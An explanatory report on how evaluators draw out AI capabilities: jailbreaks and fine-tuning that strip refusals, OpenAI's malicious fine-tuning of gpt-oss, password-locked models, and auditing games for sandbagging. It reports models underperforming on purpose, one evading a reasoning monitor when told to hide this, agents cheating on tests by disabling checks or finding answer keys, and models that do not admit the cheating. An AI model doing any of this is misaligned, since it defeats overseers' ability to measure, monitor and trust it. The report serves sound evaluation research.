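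Evaluators should record every change they try, including the ones they discard. The AI Security Institute's teams share negative results so that others don't repeat the same experiments. A list of discarded prompts also helps readers judge whether an improvement was luck, because a lucky result is more likely after three hundred attempts than after three.

The International Network wants every model graded the same way but allows the prompts to differ. When a prompt works badly with a model, the result reveals little about what that model could do with a better prompt.

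Evaluators can also have the model answer several times and choose among the answers. Majority voting takes the most common answer, so it doesn't need an answer key. Suppose a question has two options and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority of three answers is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. If the model picks the right option only 40% of the time, voting lowers its chance to about 35%. Voting makes the model more consistent, which helps on questions where it usually picks the right answer and hurts on the rest. On a test with equal numbers of 60% and 40% questions, the gains and losses cancel out.

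### Removing refusals

METR classifies ethical refusals as spurious failures because a small amount of fine-tuning is likely to remove them. An evaluator with the model's weights can do this fine-tuning. Otherwise, they can ask the developer for a helpful-only model or try jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around the safeguards. Jailbreaks are the weakest of these options, because when the model fails a task, it may only mean that the jailbreak didn't work.

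Removing refusals can also damage a model's other abilities, so evaluators need to check the helpful-only version on ordinary benchmarks. The International Network asks them to state whether the safeguards were on, justify the choice and describe any jailbreaks they tried. Evaluators can leave the safeguards on to test what the released product will do, or turn them off to find out what the model could do if the safeguards failed.

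### The final score

After tuning, the evaluators run the agent on the held-out tasks. The International Network allows these tasks to be used only for this final run. METR, however, lets evaluators repair spurious failures even during the final test. It reasons that such a repair would work on nearly any task, so it does not amount to tuning on the test. But METR acknowledges that this method will overestimate a model's abilities if evaluators mistake real failures for spurious ones.

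METR is much stricter about discarding successes. Evaluators may change and rerun a task that looks too easy only if there is a clear bug, or if people who repeat the task also find it significantly easier than before. They also need specific evidence of memorisation to exclude a task with a high score. The rules are lopsided because METR is worried about developers who want a low score so that they face fewer restrictions.

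If the 95% confidence interval includes the level at which a developer has promised extra precautions, METR's protocol lets evaluators either treat the model as above that level or run all the tasks again until the whole interval lies below it. Repeated runs give more chances to get a low result by luck, so the second option needs a statistical correction. Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and do not expect another team to do significantly better.

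### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues used many of these steps to test them (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). OpenAI would not be able to withdraw the models or add safeguards after release, so testing only the released version would have missed much of the risk. The researchers therefore tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning.

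They imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, has good software for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful answers), can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing. They assumed that this attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch, although the budget might be large enough. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the original training run as 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The assumption therefore depends mostly on the attacker's lack of expertise.

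Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and scores on general benchmarks held up. For biology, they then trained the model to alternate between reasoning and browsing the web, using a mix of specialist questions. Early experiments had shown that the model was weakest, relative to experts, at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team added training data for that skill.

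For cybersecurity, they trained the model to solve security puzzles in a terminal, with web access. They trained on 264 puzzles, used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test. They also blocked websites that contained solutions.

Wallace and colleagues mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, that threshold means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. They used a helpful-only o3 for biology but the released version for cybersecurity, where it refused only 0.7% of the time. They also compared gpt-oss's biology results with those of the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table shows the results.

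| Test | Expert baseline | Against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | about 20% | lower | no clear difference |
| Tacit knowledge in biology | 63% or 80% | 1 point higher | about equal to Kimi K2 |
| Mistakes in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 42% or 54% | lower | slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Mistakes in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | lower | significantly higher |
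| Four biology tests by SecureBio, on average | not given | similar | about 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional-level security puzzles | none | 3 points lower | not compared |
| Simulated computer networks | none | both 0% without hints | not compared |

On the long-form questions, the released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline. On tacit knowledge, the fine-tuned model scored above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but not above 80%, the score of the experts' most common answers. It fell short of the experts on both protocol tests, despite the extra training data. The one-point lead over o3 means little, because the model card, which used a slightly different version of gpt-oss, ranks o3 first on that test.

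### What did not help

Wallace and colleagues report results for majority voting on only one test, the multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, where it brought no improvement. They do not explain why, but one would expect this if the model mostly gave the same wrong answer each time it missed a question.

In cybersecurity, even the main training had little effect. The gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. Most of the improvement in biology had come from removing refusals and from the browser, but neither mattered here because the original model never refused the security tasks and the fine-tuned model rarely benefited from browsing. It didn't try to browse in 74% of its runs, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

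Wallace and colleagues also trained the model on a stronger model's successful solutions, and had it propose several next steps and pick the best one. None of these extra methods added more than four percentage points.

Trying again and again would eventually help. To estimate how many attempts it would take, they fitted a formula for the share of puzzles solved in at least one of k attempts:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

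Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α allows for attempts that resemble one another. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If p is 20% and α is 0.5, then 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. For the professional-level puzzles, the fitted curve reached 75% at 367 attempts. Wallace and colleagues think that a well-resourced attacker might afford this many attempts in an isolated environment but would probably not risk them on a live system. The estimate may overstate the attacker's chances, because the formula always approaches 100% and the model might never solve some puzzles.

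The cybersecurity results may also understate what gpt-oss could do. The agents gave up early and guessed, wasted time on slow commands and made mistakes when calling tools. Wallace and colleagues regard these as general weaknesses in acting as an agent. Under METR's guidelines, though, giving up with plenty of budget left is a spurious failure, which evaluators should fix before they score the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffold was simple and that more elaborate ones have improved results elsewhere.

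### The rival models did not get the same training

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model. The three rival models had no extra training and, in the main comparison, no browser. The researchers got past those models' refusals with jailbreaks and repeated sampling. They also tested Perplexity's Deep Research, which seems to be built on DeepSeek R1, as a rough guide to what a browser might add. They acknowledge that they are underestimating the worst-case capabilities of the other open models.

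OpenAI wanted to know whether gpt-oss would add much to the danger from models that anyone could already download. Testing those rival models at less than full strength exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, which, if anything, strengthens the finding that the lead was small. But the rivals' scores are a poor guide to how dangerous open models were in mid-2025, because an attacker could have fine-tuned the rivals too.

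Even with better testing of the rivals, the comparison could miss a serious risk that builds up over a series of open models, each only slightly more capable than the last. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method before it ran the experiments on gpt-oss. METR saw an early draft, details of the training data and results from a trial on another model, o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. One of these led to the extra training on laboratory protocols. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17. METR's table adds up to eight, perhaps because METR considers one of the urgent recommendations only partly addressed.

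METR recommended that OpenAI publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement based on test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not reveal the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

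The complaint matters because the conclusion can change with the baseline. METR notes that o3 beat the experts on three of four biology tests and fell short only on ProtocolQA. The model card gives two expert baselines for the tacit-knowledge test, 63% and 80%, and o3 beat only the lower one. Without the criteria, outsiders can't tell which baseline counts, or whether a model that passed ProtocolQA would be classified as High. METR suggests that developers could at least share concrete thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests.

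In this review, OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the report. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft, but it says its conclusions did not change.

OpenAI acted on 11 of the outside reviewers' 22 recommendations. It declined, for example, to have the model choose the best of several attempts on every test, because it expected little gain.

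### How hard should evaluators push?

Evaluators disagree about how much effort is appropriate. The attacker in the gpt-oss study had OpenAI's own training methods, and Wallace and colleagues say that building some of the datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have. But the biology threshold is about novices, and a novice could not have obtained the fine-tuned model's capabilities on the day of the release, so its scores overstate what such a user would achieve.

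But skilled people share their work. For many open models, anyone can download a version with the refusals already removed. METR also describes a case outside OpenAI's assumptions, in which a biology start-up retrains a model heavily for its own purposes and then publishes the weights. A novice could then use the retrained model without having the skill to produce it. The results of a test with light elicitation may therefore be valid for an open model only until somebody publishes a better version. Users who can reach a model only through the developer's service can share prompts and scaffolds but not retrained weights.

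The two mistakes also have different consequences. A developer that underestimates a model can still add safeguards if the model is hosted, but can't recall an open model. Overestimating a model can lead to needless delays and restrictions, though METR's protocol reduces them. When a model reaches a worrying score, METR usually advises pausing and testing more thoroughly before paying for expensive precautions.

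METR's guidelines are a compromise between light and maximal elicitation. They aim for what moderate effort could achieve, but let evaluators count easily fixable failures as fixed instead of fixing them all. The weak point is that evaluators have to judge which failures would be easy to fix, and they may be wrong about a new kind of model. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* calls how well elicitation works "a messy empirical question".

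In the gpt-oss study, removing refusals and adding a browser accounted for most of the gain in biology, while specialised training in cybersecurity added almost nothing. These results are a reason to take the basic steps first, but only a weak reason to skip fine-tuning in general. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to reason and use tools, so it had less left to gain than a model without that training.

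An evaluator with enough time can test both a set-up ordinary users would have and the strongest one available. If the scores are close, it hardly matters which one to use for that model. If they are far apart, as on the long-form biology questions, the risk depends on how many people can obtain the stronger set-up.

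## How can evaluators know whether they have missed something?

OpenAI's researchers tried several ways to raise gpt-oss's score in cybersecurity, and hardly any of them worked. The model may already have been close to its ceiling, or the researchers may not have found the right method. The score would look the same either way. To tell which explanation is right, the researchers would have to know the model's true ceiling, C(A, b), and nobody knows that for any real model.

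Evaluators can train a capable model to hide an ability whose full level they already know, then check how much of it an elicitation method recovers. *Password-locked models*, an early post on the idea from the research group Redwood Research, gives two reasons for doing this. Evaluators can test their evaluations on models that "aren't trying", and they can learn how well an organisation could hide what its models can do.

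### An ability behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do well only when the prompt contained a password. For programming problems, they went through these steps:

1. They fine-tuned a Deepseek model with 7 billion parameters to write good solutions, and trained a much weaker model, with 1 billion, to imitate it as best it could.
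2. They collected solutions from both.
3. They took a fresh copy of the Deepseek model and trained it to give the strong solution when the password surrounded the problem and the weak one when it did not.
4. They measured this locked model's score on new problems with and without the password. The difference is the hidden ability.
5. They applied an elicitation method that did not use the password and measured the score again.

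If x is a problem, the training data in step 3 are:

{(x, weak solution)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong solution)}

One can express the result as the share of the hidden ability that the method recovered:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

Suppose the locked model scores 10% without the password and 50% with it, and fine-tuning without the password raises the score to 46%. Fine-tuning has then recovered 36 of the 40 percentage points that the password unlocks, or 90%.

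On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a whole solution. Fine-tuning on one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password.

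The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When they came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model performed better than Llama but often far below its full ability, however many demonstrations it got. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens a test in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

They also tried reinforcement learning, which can be used when nobody can demonstrate the task but someone can grade the answers. In one version, the model wrote 640 solutions per round and trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the ability in programming but did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to learn from.

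### A harder lock

A method that recovers a weakly hidden ability may fail on one that is hidden more securely. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) therefore hid abilities in two ways, with ordinary password-locking and with password-locking plus circuit breaking, the technique that O'Brien and colleagues used to disrupt a model's processing of hazardous text. They then compared how well prompting, steering and fine-tuning recovered these abilities.

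On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability under both locks, while steering failed. On programming problems, only fine-tuning worked against the harder lock. This may be because a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, while a program needs hundreds of correct tokens in a row, so a prompt that only partly gets past the lock may be enough to answer a question but not to write a program. Hofstätter and colleagues also found signs that combining methods helps, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it.

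An evaluator who had validated a set of prompts only on multiple-choice questions would have been far too confident about programming.

### Abilities that nobody hid on purpose

Developers do not usually lock a model's abilities behind passwords, but ordinary training can hide them by accident. An attempt to remove dangerous knowledge may only suppress it, and training a model not to refuse may still leave it giving poor answers. How much can we learn about these cases from experiments with password-locked models?

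Greenblatt and colleagues list three differences, and all of them could make the locked models easier to unlock:

- A lock can be one simple rule, whereas a naturally hidden ability may depend on the context in complicated ways.
- The researchers had trained the locked model to do the task well with the password, so good answers may lie closer to the surface than they would in an ordinary model.
- The weak solutions came from a model that was imitating the strong one, which gave reinforcement learning some good answers to build on.

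Fine-tuning often changes a model only superficially, so a lock added by fine-tuning might be unusually easy to remove. To test this, researchers trained very small models on a toy task, locking some from the start of training and others afterwards. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but the total was still small.

A method's failure on a locked model is more informative than its success. If a method can't recover an ability that researchers know the model has, evaluators should not rely on it for a real model. Success is weaker evidence because the locked ability may have been easy to recover. But abilities hidden in real models are not always harder to recover. For example, a little fine-tuning removes most refusals, which nobody designed to resist it.

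However good the lock is, researchers can hide only an ability that they already know how to bring out, because otherwise they couldn't measure the ceiling. Experiments of this kind therefore can't reveal an ability that no known method elicits.

### Models that underperform on purpose

More worryingly, a model may deliberately do badly because a good score would have consequences, such as restrictions or retraining. Researchers call this sandbagging. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that it is hard to establish because underperformance is relative to the model's capability, which the evaluator may not know.

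Models can deliberately underperform on tests when told to. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites earlier work in which leading models underperformed selectively on instruction, and other work in which some did so without being told to, in scenarios that researchers had constructed to give the model a motive. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to 2025, found that models could sometimes underperform when prompted but reported no evidence yet of spontaneous attempts.

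A model's ability to underperform on purpose does not always lower its scores. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers altered the prompt to make models more aware of being tested, and the models underperformed more. On programming tasks, though, the models wrote about underperforming in their reasoning and then produced correct code.

One proposed check for deliberate underperformance comes from neuropsychology, where clinicians use it on patients who may be faking memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who guesses will get about 25 right, with a standard error of about 4. A score of 12 is very unlikely by chance, so it suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* tried this check on small language models told to underperform. The models favoured certain positions in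 the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers, so the check did not detect their underperformance.

A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), treats that tendency as a possible sign of deliberate underperformance. Llama-3-8B put 58% of its answers in two positions, E and F. Such a lopsided pattern might reveal deliberate underperformance even when a model's score looks plausible, but the evidence comes from small models told to underperform, and a stronger model may behave quite differently.

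Evaluators can also have a second model read the reasoning that the first one writes before it answers. This used to work well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI told two models to do worse on the WMDP questions, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to hide this, a monitor that read only their reasoning caught nearly 100% of the older model GPT-5.6 Sol's underperformance, but less than 11% of GPT-6 Astra's. On an internal software benchmark, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

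OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. When OpenAI told Astra only that a monitor was reading its reasoning, detection on WMDP did not get worse. The results therefore show Astra's ability to evade monitoring rather than its inclination to do so. They also make a clean record from this kind of monitor much weaker evidence than it was a year ago.

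### The auditing games

The researchers in these studies knew which models were underperforming. Real evaluators have to work that out, without mistaking models that are simply weak for underperforming ones. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set up a contest at the AI Security Institute to test both skills. A red team prepared five models. Two were password-locked and three were harmless, though some of the harmless ones had odd habits that could look suspicious. A blue team had to work out which was which.

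In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read the models' answers, try prompts and use probes, which are simple programs that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models on a few good demonstrations. The table shows the team's estimate of the probability that each model was underperforming. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a locked model or at most 50% for a harmless one.

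| Model | Truth | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Flipping a coin for each model would have got two or three right on average. After the first phase, the team wrote that Cedar was the only model it would be confident releasing. Even the correct verdict on Oak relied mostly on a reasoning test where Oak performed at full ability, and less on the security puzzles where it did not.

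What evaluators expect of a model can affect how they interpret its mistakes. The red team made Yew, a small, ordinary Llama model, look much larger by adding layers that did nothing. The blue team expected better performance from a model of that size and wrongly concluded that its mistakes were deliberate.

The probes pointed to Cedar in the first phase, but they also raised false alarms on other models, and the team did not trust them enough to act on the results. Fine-tuning worked much better. A single demonstration of the task being tested restored the full performance of both locked models, although the researchers confirmed this for Oak only after the game, because the blue team had run out of time.

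Harmless models sometimes improved too. One demonstration raised Baobab's score by 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the team continued to suspect Baobab. Removing underperformance is therefore easier than proving it was there. This makes little difference when measuring capability, since evaluators want the higher score whatever caused the lower one, but anyone who wants to know whether the model can be trusted needs to know the cause.

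The game was deliberately hard. The blue team did better in an easier trial game, with no false alarms. The rules also probably led it to exaggerate its estimates. The red team had trained the underperformance directly into the models, so the models did not need to reason about it and left no written plan to find. However, Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with its own reasons to underperform might resist fine-tuning better than a password-locked one. The two games involved only one blue team and ten models, too few to establish a general detection rate.

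### Can a test put an upper limit on risk?

A test score is a lower bound on a model's capability, but a developer deciding whether to release the model needs an upper bound. There are two main arguments that elicitation can provide that upper bound.

The cheaper argument relies on prompting a helpful-only model, which a developer can reuse for every dangerous capability. It has three premises:

1. The evaluators have listed all the ways in which the model might do worse in the test than in use.
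2. Training the model to be helpful-only removes most of them.
3. The rest are unlikely to occur.

Nobody can show that a list of reasons a model might perform below its ability is complete, but one that covers refusal, imitation of mediocre human work and deliberate underperformance is a reasonable start.

The second premise holds for habits that also appear during the helpful-only training. A model that refuses harmful requests will refuse some in the training data, which lets the training correct the habit. But a model that underperforms only on a few important tests may never do so during training. In the auditing game, the blue team trained models to comply with harmful requests, and refusals fell almost to zero. Neither locked model improved, and most scores got worse. Earlier studies had more success with the same method, but they often used training data that was more similar to the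 tests.

The argument therefore depends heavily on the third premise. A developer could once defend it by saying that models were not capable of covert underperformance, but OpenAI's results for Astra rule this out for the strongest models. It can also point out that the model's scores fit the trend from earlier models and show no strange gaps between tasks. That is some evidence, but Cedar's results looked normal to the blue team and Yew's did not. The best remaining support is that researchers have not seen models covertly underperform spontaneously in ordinary tests. This is a reason to think the behavior is uncommon, but it depends on detection methods that often fail.

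The other argument relies on fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task itself, or on something very close to it. Its premises are different:

1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it also does so on the training tasks.
2. The training penalises underperformance.
3. The training removes what it penalises.

Suppose evaluators have ten dangerous tasks and randomly choose five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test half and the model is never trained on it. Oak was such a case. Demonstrations of other tasks did not raise its score on security puzzles, which is partly why the blue team cleared it. Evaluators can rely on the first premise only when the training tasks closely match the test tasks.

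The second premise fails when the demonstrations are worse than the model's best work, as Llama 7B's were, or when the graders can't recognise better work. This problem was minor in 2024, when a human expert could outdo most models on most tasks, but it is serious now that models solve problems no human had solved.

The third premise has the best experimental support, since one good demonstration was enough in both sets of experiments. The premise is weaker for reinforcement learning, which can only reward good answers that the model gives. If one answer in 1,000 is good, a batch of 640 has about a 47% chance of containing at least one. If one in 100,000 is good, the chance is about 0.6%, so there is almost nothing to reward.

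Fine-tuning may also teach the model something new. Oak's score on the security puzzles rose by about 35 points after one demonstration, although the password revealed only 13 points of hidden ability. Evaluators may therefore overestimate what the model could already do, but that is the safer error when they want an upper bound.

Fine-tuning on the task is the stronger argument when evaluators have good demonstrations of what they are worried about. For open-ended work such as research, they often lack both demonstrations and a reliable way to grade, in which case neither argument sets a firm limit on what the model can do. Both arguments apply only to the aids the evaluators tested, so a new scaffold or tool can invalidate the conclusion.

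### Leaving a margin

Without a firm upper bound, a developer can still allow for the gap by acting before the measured score reaches the capability threshold. Let T be the threshold, s the measured score and g the assumed elicitation gap. The developer adds safeguards if:

s + g ≥ T

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can solve 60% of a set of 100 tasks, and its new model solves 48%. If the developer treats that score as the most the model can do, it releases the model without the extra safeguards. But its previous model scored 40% in the company's own tests, and outside users later got it to 55%. If the new model has the same 15-point gap, it can solve 63% of the tasks (48 + 15) and needs the safeguards.

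If the developer argues that its testing has improved and assumes a gap of only 5 points, the total is 53% and the decision changes back. But the score of 48% is also subject to sampling error, with a standard error of about 5 points. A one-sided 95% allowance for that error adds about 8 points, bringing the total to 61%. Adding both allowances in full is cautious, because it assumes both that the sample gave a low score by chance and that elicitation missed 5 points.

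Adding a fixed number of points makes little sense near the top of the scale, since a model that scores 90% can't gain 15. Evaluators can instead assume that better elicitation fixes a certain share of the failures. Users cut the previous model's failures from 60 to 45, which is a quarter. Fixing a quarter of the new model's 52 failures would add 13 points and raise its score to 61%, still above the threshold. For a model that scores 90%, the same assumption adds only 2.5 points.

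OpenAI adjusted for refusals and partial answers when it tested GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 63.33% on 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge in biology, below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%. But it had refused or only partly answered many of the questions. Counting all of those as correct raised the score to 90.00%, and OpenAI includes this test among the three, out of four, on which the model exceeded the threshold for "High" capability.

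These percentages correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers, so the result depends on 16 questions. The model would have had to know at least 10 of them to reach 80%. It got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%, so it probably knew that many. On an open-ended test about laboratory protocols, the same adjustment raised the score only from 41% to 45%, still below the threshold of 54%.

The adjustment covers refusals and nothing else, and OpenAI still describes its results as a lower bound.

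The margin g is hard to choose. Experiments with locked models can show how much of a known ability a team's methods recover, and the history of earlier models shows how much outsiders later added, but neither guarantees anything about the next model. Project Naptime's scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score in one category by 69 points, a gap that hardly any developer would have assumed. A margin that large would put almost every model over the threshold, so the test would no longer affect the decision.

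Public use can also reveal what evaluators missed. In a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR was more confident in this because the model had already been public for weeks without major incidents or "dramatic new capability demonstrations". Thousands of users try more set-ups than any team of evaluators can, but their discoveries come after the release, which is too late for a model whose weights are public.

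## When is a score with tools wrong?

A score with tools is often wrong. If an agent with a browser finds the answer key, or a way past the grader, its score is too high. If the browser breaks or the model refuses halfway through, the score is too low. Both errors can occur in the same test, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Evaluators who add a safety margin allow for abilities they failed to bring out, but they still assume that the measured score is correct.

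### Finding the answer instead of working it out

Search lets an agent look up facts it lacks, but the web also contains many test questions with their answers. Researchers call it search-time contamination when an agent finds this material during a test. It can affect even a model whose training ended before anyone wrote the test.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at the data company Scale AI ran three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They then checked the logs for copies of the tests on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. The agents retrieved such a copy for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% in SimpleQA and 2–4% in GPQA. In some runs, the agent had worked out its own answer but replaced it with the one in the copy.

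On Humanity's Last Exam, one agent scored over 10 points higher on the contaminated questions than on the rest, and another over 20, but those questions might just have been easier. To check, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked the contaminated questions again, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If that figure is in percentage points, the leak added about half a point to the score on the whole test, since 3.4% of the questions were contaminated. Legitimate search had a much larger effect, roughly tripling one agent's score. Still, half a point matters on a test where o3 led o4-mini by only 2.2 points.

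The true effect is probably larger, because the check caught only Hugging Face addresses that contained the test's name. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell when Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each test's release, so later pages seem to have helped. But their date filter was imperfect because it relied on information that some pages lack.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for leaks across the whole web and used medical questions, which exam-preparation sites reprint widely. Their main agent opened a page with both the question and its answer for nearly a quarter of questions in MedMCQA, an older test, but for only 3 of 149 from Humanity's Last Exam. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited such pages for 60 of 100 questions from another exam set.

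Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%. They assume that questions with and without leaks are equally hard, which is doubtful. On MedMCQA, the agent got 62% right when it had found the question without the answer, and 84% when the search had only turned up the address of a suspicious site. Seeing the question again is unlikely to have lowered its score, so the agent probably searched longest on the questions it found hardest and came across more copies of them.

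Han and colleagues recommend testing search agents on questions designed for searching, such as those in BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find on the web, but BrowseComp has leaked too. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Anthropic corrected the model's scores in March 2026 after an improved detection program found cases that the original had missed. The improved program found three such cases for a single agent, and Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

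For a team of agents, the program found 11 cases. This time Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran those 11 problems. The agents still solved eight, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9%. A model that copied an answer might well have found it without the leaked pages, so marking every such case wrong can understate what the model can do.

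### Passing the test without doing the task

Some agents pass by exploiting how evaluators built the test. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched for cheating in old test logs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's counterpart to AISI. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. The table gives lower bounds on the share of logs in which cheating led to a successful solution.

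| Test | What the agents did | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found published solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled a check or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (known security flaws) | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

In one repair task, o4-mini had to fix a bug that was setting off a check inside the program. It disabled the check.

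To decide whether looking something up counts as cheating, CAISI asks whether the information would be available in the situation that the test imitates. A programmer fixing a new bug can't download a later version of the program that already contains the fix, so an agent that downloads one during a test isn't showing a skill its users could rely on.

Failed attempts to cheat are much more common. Every model tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench puzzle, and none succeeded. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all the models in its analysis tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. The rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These figures count attempts, so they are not comparable with CAISI's. AISI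 staff read transcripts before publishing a capability result and know of no successful cheating in its published results.

More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than less capable ones. AISI concludes that the details of a model's training matter a great deal.

Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable check. The models described their actions as wrong less than half the time, perhaps partly because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of the actions that AISI classified as cheating, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases.

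### Runs that fail for the wrong reason

Failures need checking as well as surprising successes. AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts in which nine models each made ten attempts at each of 71 security puzzles. The models, which AISI refers to by code names, date from February 2024 to May 2025.

About 30% of model B4's transcripts ran to around 800 messages. In these, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually submitted the refusal as its answer, the scaffold returned a message saying the answer was wrong, and B4 refused again. It called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 runs.

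Three other models gave up more gradually. They called their tools less and less, and wrote messages declaring the task impossible, asking the user for help or summarising their progress. The scaffold's messages telling them to continue used up tokens and cluttered the context. Two models also hardly used their reasoning mode, even though AISI had set it to high.

AISI did not fix these problems and rerun the puzzles, so the study doesn't show how much the scores would have risen. B4's score might have risen a lot. The two newest models rarely gave up in the runs that AISI scanned, but one of them, B5, still had a warning about the developer's usage policy in 31% of its transcripts.

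Timeouts can affect more questions than leaks do. In the Scale AI study, Perplexity's most thorough agent failed to return an answer to 121 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, even with a one-hour limit and five tries. Only 80 of its answers were contaminated. Han and colleagues left those 121 questions out of their calculations. Counting them as wrong would have lowered the agent's score by about 5% in relative terms.

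In safety tests, broken tools can make an agent look safer than it is, because an agent can't leak information by email if its email tool doesn't work. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Participants from Singapore, Kenya, the UK and elsewhere tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, in nine languages. Their main aim was to learn how to run such tests.

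When a technical failure prevented the human graders from judging whether an agent would have acted safely, they marked the run "NA". The exercise's pass rate is the number of safe runs divided by the number of all tasks, including those marked "NA". With 70 safe runs, 20 unsafe runs and 10 technical failures, the pass rate is 70%, but it would be 78% if the technical failures were excluded. Readers need the number of "NA" runs to tell whether a lower pass rate comes from unsafe behavior or from technical failures.

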